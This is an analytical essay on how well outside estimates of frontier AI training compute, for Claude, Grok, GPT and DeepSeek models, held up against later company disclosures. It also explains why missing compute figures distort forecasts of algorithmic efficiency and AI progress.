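In November 2025, Elon Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. His remark is about as strong as spoken evidence gets for the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, because he ran the company that built them, but the numbers were round and he was speaking to investors. Grok 5 was still in training, so xAI could have changed its size before release.

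Musk did not say how many of the parameters were active, so his remark is little help in estimating compute. It is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3. If xAI had trained Grok 3 on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did V4-Pro, that much compute would imply about 2.3 trillion active parameters under the rule of six, more than three-quarters of the total. If only a tenth were active, xAI would have needed about 256 trillion training tokens. Grok 3 may be an unusually dense model, xAI may have used far more data than DeepSeek, or the compute estimate may be too high.

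## How close were the estimates when the companies later spoke?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. His post gave outsiders their best chance so far to check their estimates. He said that "most of the Claude models we released this year" took less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, also quotes him as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less". For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6e26 FLOP to train Grok 3, released in February 2025.

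### What the statement covers

According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed in a second post that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Anthropic did not get under 1e26 by leaving out a large post-training stage.

Other choices about what to count remain open. On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who also led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news site, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic still needs a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but that the total for a single training run has become a poor guide to a model's ability. The limit of 1e26 therefore applies to single runs and probably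 excludes experiments. Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish is reported to have said whether it includes the compute used to write synthetic data or to run a teacher model.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about model sizes and AI hardware on LessWrong, raised the possibility that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5 by distillation. He also suggested that Anthropic may keep pretraining the same model and release successive stages of it under new names. If so, a compute figure for a later stage could cover all of the model's training or only the newest part.

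The statement also names no models, and "most" allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov argued that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 1e26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The models below 1e26 would then include the later Opus 4 models and possibly Opus 5. That reading leaves few frontier models that McCandlish could have meant. Opus 5.5 would be an obvious candidate, since it scored 177.4 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index in September, against 174.6 for Fable 5.1 a month earlier. If Opus 5.5 used more than 1e26, McCandlish must have meant Opus models from earlier in the year.

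The statement does not cover models that Anthropic has not released. Kaplan's charts include three such models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is the strongest the company uses internally.

No outsider has audited the claim, and Anthropic could benefit from looking efficient. But it also had reasons not to publish the information. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, says McCandlish acknowledged that doing so would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. The company was also asking for a lower legal threshold that would cover more of its own models. Inventing a figure would also be risky, since many employees know the real ones.

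### The estimate that missed

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3e26 operations in 8-bit precision for the initial training of the Opus 4 series. In December 2024, Anthropic said that a cluster under construction would have five times the computing power used to train its current leading models. Nesov estimated that the new cluster was equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, which put the old one at about 50,000. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (Nesov, 2026) gives the other assumptions: three months of training, 40 percent utilization, and a peak speed of about 2e15 operations per second for an H100 in 8-bit precision.

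50,000 × (7.9 × 10⁶ seconds) × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Nesov then used scaling laws to estimate the model's size. Meta's optimum for a dense model was about 40 tokens per parameter, and Nesov tripled this to 120 for a mixture of experts that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model with 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each would take 3.0e26 FLOP.

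The new information prompted a revision within a day. The last row of the table follows from the others by the rule of six.

| Assumption about Opus 4 models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training cluster, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilization when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
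| Training compute | 3.0e26 FLOP | 7.3e25 FLOP |

The FLOP estimate fell by a factor of four because the revision halved the number of chips and switched to 16-bit, which halves the chips' peak speed. If the revision is right, estimates of the training run's cost or electricity use based on Nesov's original figures would have been too high by a factor of two, and the FLOP total by a factor of four.

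Nesov changed the utilization to keep the model consistent with its price. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, which would make Anthropic's profit per token implausibly large compared with other analysts' estimates. Assuming that the chips work less efficiently brings the cost back up. The cost of processing input depends on active parameters divided by utilization, and this ratio barely changes. It is about 1,080 billion with 650 billion active parameters and a utilization of 0.6, and about 1,130 billion with 450 billion and 0.4. The price of Opus therefore fits both versions equally well, although one implies four times as much training compute as the other.

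Anthropic's statement doesn't show which assumption was wrong. A model with the original 650 billion active parameters would also fall just under 1e26 if Anthropic had trained it on 25 trillion tokens instead of 78 trillion. Nesov reached 7.3e25 by choosing assumptions that would bring the total under the announced limit, so the figure isn't a new measurement, and "considerably less" could mean a much lower one.

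Nesov also applied the correction to models that the statement probably doesn't cover. *Model size scaling* had put the largest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5, at 1.3e27 FLOP in 8-bit. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov used 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit for Fable 5 and lowered the guess for an even larger model planned for 2027 from 6e27 to 1.5e27. Each new figure is about a quarter of the old one. That is reasonable if Anthropic trains all its models in 16-bit and on fewer chips than Nesov had thought, but the only evidence is about the smaller models.

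### Epoch AI's estimates for Claude

Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP has no Claude model from 2026 to compare with the statement. The latest Claude models listed are Opus 4, at 1.5e26 FLOP, and Sonnet 4, at 5e25 FLOP, both from May 2025.

The estimate for Opus 4 can be checked only indirectly. Before the statement, Nesov suspected that the 2026 Opus 4 models came from the same pretraining run as the original. If so, and if any of them stayed below 1e26 in total, the original did too. Epoch AI's central estimate would then be at least 1.5 times too high, though its probable range, 5e25 to 2e26, could still contain the true value. But Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds with Opus 4.5 and changed the tokenizer with Opus 4.7. Both changes suggest that it may have started again with a different, smaller model, in which case the statement can't be used to check the estimate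 for Opus 4.

Anthropic had corrected outsiders once before. In February 2025, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick described Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a newsletter as part of a new generation of AI models. Anthropic told him that the model would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP is consistent with that statement, but it isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI based it on the cost Anthropic gave.

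The estimate for the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a better test. Epoch AI imputed 3.6e25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores, without using its cost. That much compute would cost about $51 million on H100s at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization in 16-bit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the model had cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $50 million, the estimate was between about right and 2.5 times too high. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have paid a different price or used other chips.

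Amodei also said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not involved any larger or more expensive model, which contradicts Erdil's suggestion a month earlier that Anthropic had probably distilled it from one.

### Checks from published weights and chip-hours

Companies that keep a model's scale secret sometimes release its parameters later. xAI did so with Grok-2 in August 2025, a year after the model came out. Counting them gives a total of about 270 billion, of which about 115 billion are active for each token.

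Epoch AI had estimated Grok-2's training compute at 3.0e25 FLOP from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. The files do not show how much text xAI used, but the active parameters make it possible to work out how many training tokens the estimate requires:

3.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ tokens

For the estimate to be right, xAI would have had to train on 43 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in the same year and more than the 33 trillion DeepSeek used for V4-Pro in 2026. If xAI had used as much text as Meta, training would have taken 1.1e25 FLOP, and the estimate would be 2.8 times the true figure. The estimate was likely too high, but xAI could have trained on an unusual amount of text or repeated some of it many times.

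The comparison is firmer for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek later published the chip-hours used to train it. They suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for the model's reinforcement learning was about five times too high, and probably more, since chips usually run less efficiently at that stage than in pretraining.

| Model | Estimate and method | Later disclosure | Estimate ÷ disclosed value |
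|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 models of 2026 | Nesov, 2026: 3e26 FLOP, from chips | December 2026: most 2026 Claude models below 1e26 | More than 3, if they are among the "most" |
| Claude Opus 4 | Epoch AI, 2025: 1.5e26 FLOP, from comparison with other models | Same statement, indirectly | More than 1.5, if later Opus 4 models share its base |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Epoch AI, 2025: 3.4e25 FLOP, from cost | February 2025: not a 1e26 model | No independent test |
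| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Epoch AI: 3.6e25 FLOP (about $51 million), from benchmark scores | January 2025: "a few $10M's" | About 1 to 2.5 |
| Grok-2 | Epoch AI: 3.0e25 FLOP, from chips and training time | August 2025: 115 billion active parameters | About 2.8, if xAI used as much text as Meta |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | Epoch AI, 2025: a fifth of pretraining compute, from counting operations | September 2025: under 4 percent of pretraining chip-hours | About 5 or more |

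### Do the errors run in one direction?

None of the estimates in the table was clearly too low, but most of the disclosures could not have exposed a low estimate, so this is limited evidence that estimates are generally too high. A disclosure of "below 1e26" FLOP can rule out only higher estimates. If Anthropic had used 9e25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its remark would still be true even though the estimate of 3.4e25 would be much too low.

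Companies also choose when to correct outside estimates. Both times Anthropic spoke, it thought the public figure was too high. A developer that had used far more compute than outsiders believed would have less reason to correct them, since a higher figure could bring new legal duties and reveal its spending. Not every company behaves this way, as Musk has often advertised the size of xAI's clusters, but voluntary corrections are still likely to involve more overestimates than underestimates.

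The estimates were fairly clearly wrong only for R1-Zero and the Opus 4 models, and the Opus 4 case depends on which models McCandlish meant. If estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, two wrong estimates would both be too high one time in four.

There is better reason to expect an upward bias in estimates that start from chips. Nesov assumed that Anthropic's whole cluster spent three months on one model, using the format in which the chips are fastest. Real training can use less compute than that, because a company may split a cluster between projects, stop early or choose a slower, more precise format. It cannot use more chips than it has unless it adds another site. *Model size scaling* allows for part of this by giving the largest run of 2026 only 300 megawatts, when it put each company's total at 1 to 2 gigawatts. The estimate of 1.3e27 may still be too high.

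Estimates from benchmark scores can be wrong in either direction, depending on how efficient the developer is compared with the makers of the reference models. In Epoch AI's own test of the method, five of the seven listed results were too high and two were too low.

### Can better methods explain it?

McCandlish and Kaplan both attribute the low figures to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 1e26 FLOP in any run, as long as its research kept getting more productive.

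Past gains in training efficiency were large enough to make the explanation plausible for estimates based on scores. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and public training data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these come to a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. At that rate, someone who estimated a model's compute by comparing its scores with those of models two years older would get a figure about 3.5 times too high.

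Patel and Han used at most 1e19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the figure in Anthropic's statement, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. Leading companies also have private methods, and recent progress may have been faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

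On Anthropic's own test text, Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 in September 2026, lower than the 0.248 that Fable 5.1 had in August, even though Fable is the company's larger line of models. An outsider who assumed that the better model had used more compute could easily have ranked the two in the wrong order. Nesov takes the loss of Opus 5.5 as a sign that new pretraining methods helped it about as much as tripling its compute would have.

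Better algorithms are a less convincing explanation for Nesov's own error. Nesov based the estimate for the Opus 4 models on chips and training time, and better algorithms do not change how many operations a chip performs. They could only have mattered indirectly, by letting Anthropic get the model it wanted without using all the compute it had. By Nesov's account, the new methods also became available only after Anthropic had pretrained Fable 5, too late to affect the original Opus 4 run. The error more likely came from the assumptions about number format and cluster size.

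Efficiency also varies between companies. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that leading developers spend much of their compute on experiments in how best to train. By contrast, the article says, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, but it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their figures. If McCandlish is right, lowering every estimate for OpenAI, Google and xAI by the same factor as Nesov's estimate would introduce new errors.

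### Did the stated ranges contain the truth?

So far, no disclosure has clearly fallen outside a range that Epoch AI published for a model's total training compute. The largest error for a whole model was in Nesov's estimate for Opus 4, but Nesov gave no numerical range that the disclosure could be checked against.

Epoch AI's result is partly due to the width of its interval. Opus 4 would fall below the Speculative interval only if Anthropic had trained it, its largest model of mid-2025, with less than a quarter of the compute estimated for GPT-4. The narrower range in Epoch AI's notes would be wrong if the true figure were below 5e25 FLOP, which Anthropic's statement does not rule out.

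The Grok-2 estimate comes closest to a test of a narrow interval. Epoch AI graded it "high-precision", which allows an error of up to a factor of three in either direction, or roughly 1.0e25 to 9e25 FLOP. With 115 billion active parameters, the lower end corresponds to 14.5 trillion training tokens, only slightly less than Meta used. If xAI had trained on 12 trillion tokens, the actual compute would fall below the interval.

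Even a perfect record over six cases would be weak evidence that the intervals are reliable, because six independent 90 percent intervals would all contain the true value only slightly more than half the time. These six cases are not independent, since four concern Anthropic and one of those four estimates was based on the company's own remark. No comparable disclosure exists for any OpenAI or Google model released since GPT-4.

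## What does missing compute data do to forecasts?

AI models improve because developers use more training compute and because they get more capability out of each operation. Forecasters try to measure the two separately, since different things could slow each one. Growth in compute depends on money, chips and electricity. In 2025, a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong forecast, put the cost of a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus at about $200 billion and expected scaling to slow after companies had built sites of that size. Better methods depend on research, and other developers can copy them without building anything.

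### Dividing up the growth

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, including gains from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that forecasters multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If new methods let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, the same amount of training compute yields three times as much effective compute.

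Nobody observes effective compute directly, so forecasters infer its growth from how much models improved. They then divide that growth by the growth in training compute and attribute the rest to efficiency. Any error in the compute figure therefore becomes an error in the efficiency figure.

Suppose effective compute rose 30-fold in a year. A forecaster who thinks training compute grew 10-fold will conclude that efficiency rose 3-fold. If training compute actually grew 2.5-fold, efficiency rose 12-fold. The table shows how long the next 30-fold rise would take if either training compute or efficiency stopped growing and the other continued at the same rate.

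| Growth in training compute | Gain in efficiency | Next 30-fold rise if compute stops growing | Next 30-fold rise if efficiency stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 12-fold | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |

Two forecasters who accepted different rows would agree on how much AI had improved so far but disagree by more than a factor of two on how much a shortage of chips or electricity would affect progress.

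Real estimates of the efficiency gain differ by more than this. Epoch AI collected four studies, mostly of pretraining, whose central estimates run from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The article's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. If a capability takes 1e26 FLOP today, a 2-fold annual gain would cut that to 2.5e25 in two years, still beyond most companies. A 50-fold annual gain would cut it to 4e22, about an eighth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

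Efficiency also matters to forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. The usual model defines the returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If the returns are above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next. Epoch AI points out that earlier estimates of the returns assumed that efficiency grew 3-fold a year, which is 1.6 doublings. Growth of 10-fold a year is 3.3 doublings, so using that rate would roughly double the estimates. An estimate of 0.6, for example, would rise above 1, to about 1.3.

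The same article gives a reason to lower them again. Some methods help more as training runs grow. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3e16. When developers scale up such a method, the measured efficiency rises even if nobody discovers anything new. Patel and Han likewise think the main benefit of better model designs was to make larger amounts of compute usable.

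Researchers who train their own models, as Patel and Han did, know exactly how much compute they used, but they can only afford small runs. Results from those runs may not hold at larger scales. Patel and Han warn, for example, that the gains they found from better data may shrink in large models, which have more capacity to absorb low-quality text.

### Short periods magnify the error

To measure efficiency from released models, a researcher can look for two that are about equally capable and compare their training compute:

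annual efficiency gain = (compute of older model ÷ compute of newer model)^(1 ÷ years between them)

The exponent makes the result very sensitive to errors when the models came out close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in one month compounds to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, over a year. Epoch AI doubts that this rate reflects real progress. It may only show that OpenAI trains more efficiently than xAI.

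Even good compute estimates can make measured rates of progress unreliable over short periods. Epoch AI's best confidence grade allows a threefold error in each model's compute, so the ratio between two models could be wrong by a factor of nine. That error changes the estimated annual gain by a factor of only 1.4 over six years, but by a factor of three over two years. A true rate of 3-fold a year could then appear as anything from no progress to 9-fold a year.

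Outsiders can describe the long-run trend fairly well but have little chance of detecting a recent change in it. The newest models also have the worst compute data. If outsiders overestimate the compute of new models, as they may have done for Anthropic's, they will credit compute with improvement that came from efficiency. For two models released two years apart, a fourfold overestimate of the newer model's compute would halve the apparent annual efficiency gain.

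Distillation causes the opposite error when researchers count only the student's compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if researchers ignore the compute used to train the teacher, which the student depended on. Companies rarely announce which of their models are distilled, so researchers can't reliably leave these models out.

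Some studies fit a statistical model to many AI models at once, which reduces the noise from any single pair. The Epoch AI article's author did this in an earlier paper by assuming that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who has also estimated the rate of progress, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

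### Compute inferred from capability

When outsiders infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, the imputed figure cannot be evidence of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the inference depends on an assumed relationship between the two.

Suppose the reference models score 70 percent with 4e25 FLOP, and a company with better methods reaches the same score with 1e25 FLOP but doesn't disclose its compute. Imputing compute from the score would assign the company's model 4e25 FLOP. A forecaster who compares it with the reference models will find it on their curve and conclude that efficiency has not improved, when it has improved fourfold. Adding more models with imputed compute would improve the curve's fit and make the false conclusion look better supported.

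The same problem affects estimates that rest on judgement. Epoch AI listed GPT-4.1 as above 1e25 FLOP partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5, so using that entry as evidence that more compute improves performance would be circular. Estimates that take the amount of training data from a scaling law have a similar flaw, since they assume that the developer followed it.

A careful forecaster can use only models whose developers published the inputs needed to estimate training compute. In one example from Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with other GPT models gives an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

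The models with compute data mostly come from open developers, and they may improve at a different rate from the leaders' models. A company that is catching up can learn from published work and train on a leading model's answers, so its efficiency could rise faster than the leaders'. The leaders could also be improving faster, if they have found methods that nobody else knows about yet.

### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

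In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss, but not the training compute, of 13 base models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He acknowledged that the loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

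*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o scored about 0.90, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 41 percent.

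Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR now estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

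The 2020 scaling law, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, gives a rough idea of how large this change is. From a loss of 0.90, the old rate would require effective compute to grow about 1.6-fold a year, and the new rate about 45-fold. But Kaplan and his colleagues fitted that exponent to small models and web text. If the exponent for OpenAI's code were −0.1, the new rate would require only about 7-fold growth. Outsiders therefore don't know how much effective compute rose, and they know even less about how much of the rise came from compute and how much from efficiency.

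Part of the acceleration could come from how it was measured. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the later speed-up look larger. The tokenizer change could not have caused a drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the code sample is small.

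If the acceleration is real, it may still be a single catch-up. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR's analysis should have included this explanation. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used the computing power that had built up for one or more larger training runs. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for a larger run, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months.

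The flat part of the curve supports this account. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A company that had made no visible progress in pretraining for that long had a lot to catch up on. Slow progress before 2026 also increases the ratio of the two slopes.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI used up a backlog of chips and ideas, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. If AI systems are now speeding up the research, the fast decline could continue or steepen.

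Knowing the training compute for each of the 13 models would settle part of the dispute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Compute would explain the 2026 models' lower loss if they lay on the line the older models follow, whereas a position well below that line would mean OpenAI had become more efficient. Knowing which models share a pretraining run and when each run ended would also help, because release dates can bunch together improvements that OpenAI made at different times.

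Compute figures alone could not separate gw's backlog of human research from research that AI had accelerated, because both would appear as a gain in efficiency. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI found the new methods and how much of the work AI systems did.

### Anthropic's curve and the limits of loss

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, partially tests these explanations. If the break in OpenAI's curve came only from that company's own delays, Anthropic's curve should not have one. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may be because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The comparison suggests that catching up explains some of OpenAI's acceleration, but it doesn't show whether something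 else sped up both companies.

The heights of the two curves can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own text. Anthropic's limit of 1e26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models is still useful. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4e25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimated, those models used less than three times as much compute.

Loss also doesn't reflect most of what reinforcement learning does. The news report *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) includes Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

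| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress that reasoning models brought.

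The reverse may have happened in 2026. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of December 5, METR staff hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length. On this hypothesis, OpenAI could have improved that skill while its loss stayed flat, and later lowered the loss without improving the skill as fast. The indices could also have missed an acceleration, because good tests are becoming scarce. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks are "getting harder to measure".

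To forecast from compute, an outsider would need separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, because a single total would not show whether a company had trained a larger model or used more compute to teach an existing one to reason.

### Did models keep to the trend?

GPT-5 broke a well-known trend in training compute, in which each GPT model used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which used between 1.2e26 and 5.6e26 FLOP under Epoch AI's assumptions about its cluster. If that conclusion is right, the trend overestimates GPT-5's compute by a factor of at least 1.8, and possibly more than eight.

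Epoch AI attributes the fall in compute to OpenAI's choice to scale up post-training on a smaller model. A forecaster who knew this in advance could have predicted that compute would fall and performance would improve, while one who knew only the trend in compute might have taken the fall as a sign that progress was ending.

OpenAI published no compute total for either model. Epoch AI is more confident about which model used more compute than about how much each used. This is reasonable, because an error in an assumption such as utilization would affect both estimates and largely cancel out in the comparison. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use at least as much compute as GPT-4.5. GPT-6 has come out, but outsiders still can't check the prediction without figures from OpenAI. The lower loss of OpenAI's recent base models could come from more compute, better methods, or both.

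Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold have the same weakness. Epoch AI has projected about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by early 2027. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 1e26 FLOP and 103 to 306 above 1e25 by the end of 2028, both with 90 percent intervals.

Overestimating compute makes such counts rise too early. If the compute of large models grows fourfold a year and outsiders overestimate it threefold, they will expect each count to be reached nine or ten months too soon. Anthropic's statement suggests that some error of this kind is likely, because a forecaster using earlier estimates would have put several of the company's 2026 models above 1e26.

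The counts also depend on how a new model is defined. If Anthropic released several versions of Opus 4 from one pretraining run, they could count as one model or as several. The projections may never be tested properly, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's data lack even a rough compute estimate. A count in early 2027 could fall short of 30 because there were fewer large models or because nobody could estimate their compute.

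Kumar and Manning's forecast was steadier for a relative threshold. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. A relative count is also less sensitive to errors, because overestimating every model's compute by the same factor doesn't change which models qualify. Errors that differ between companies would still change the count.

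### Who decides a forecasting question?

On forecasting platforms, people give probabilities for future events and receive a score once the answer is known. A question about training compute needs a rule for deciding the answer if the developer doesn't disclose the figure. The obvious choice is to use an outside estimate, but then forecasters have to predict the estimate as well as the event.

Forecasters in 2024 could have been asked whether Anthropic would release a model trained on more than 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2025. If the question had been resolved using Epoch AI's database, the database's figure of 1.5e26 for Claude Opus 4 would have made the answer "yes". Anthropic's later statement gives some reason to think the correct answer may have been "no". In that case, a forecaster who understood Anthropic's plans perfectly would have received a bad score.

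The estimate was too uncertain to support a firm "yes". Epoch AI graded it Speculative, which allows an error of about 31-fold in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a central estimate of 1.5e26 implies only about a 58 percent chance that the true value was above 1e26.

Question writers can reduce the problem. They can accept only figures from developers and cancel the question if none appears, though many questions about leading models would then end without an answer. They can require the estimate's whole interval to lie above the threshold, which works for open-weight models but rarely would for models from secretive companies. They can also ask explicitly what Epoch AI's database will list on a given date. That question has a clear answer, though readers could mistake the forecast for one about actual compute.

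### How far can forecasters get without company figures?

Many forecasts don't need training compute figures. Anyone with access to a model can test it, and financial reports, satellite images and permits reveal a lot about chips and power. Someone forecasting when AI will be able to do a certain task may do better by extending a trend in capability than by first guessing at compute.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this approach. It fits eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on each of four capability measures, then checks how well each curve predicts later models' results. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three measures: the ECI, a combined mathematics index, and METR's time horizon (the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time). The best fit overall uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning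 models improving two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML coding benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

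Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew 90 percent faster from April 2024. Outsiders could find this without any disclosure from companies, but capability data could not show what caused it. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, training models to write out their reasoning, and running them for longer on each question. Epoch AI's researchers could not cleanly separate the effects of these changes.

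Forecasts depend on why progress sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's records on the ECI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests it could instead have come from a jump in large-scale reinforcement learning, like OpenAI's earlier one. Data on how much compute each company used for reinforcement learning over those two years would be a good test. If Anthropic's use rose sharply just before its progress sped up, nostalgebraist's explanation would look much stronger.

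*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* shows how such a disagreement can shift a forecast date. METR's time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019 but every four months since 2024. AI would complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2027 on the faster trend, or by the end of 2029 on the slower one. The author thought the faster trend was more likely to hold.

A commenter replied that the trend might be faster because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in compute. While reinforcement learning used little compute, companies could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. The extra growth would end once the two were about equal, which the commenter guessed was nearly the case for Grok 4. By then it would have brought the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Another comment suggested an undisclosed breakthrough instead. The time-horizon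 data fit both explanations, and the compute figures that could help decide between them were guesses.

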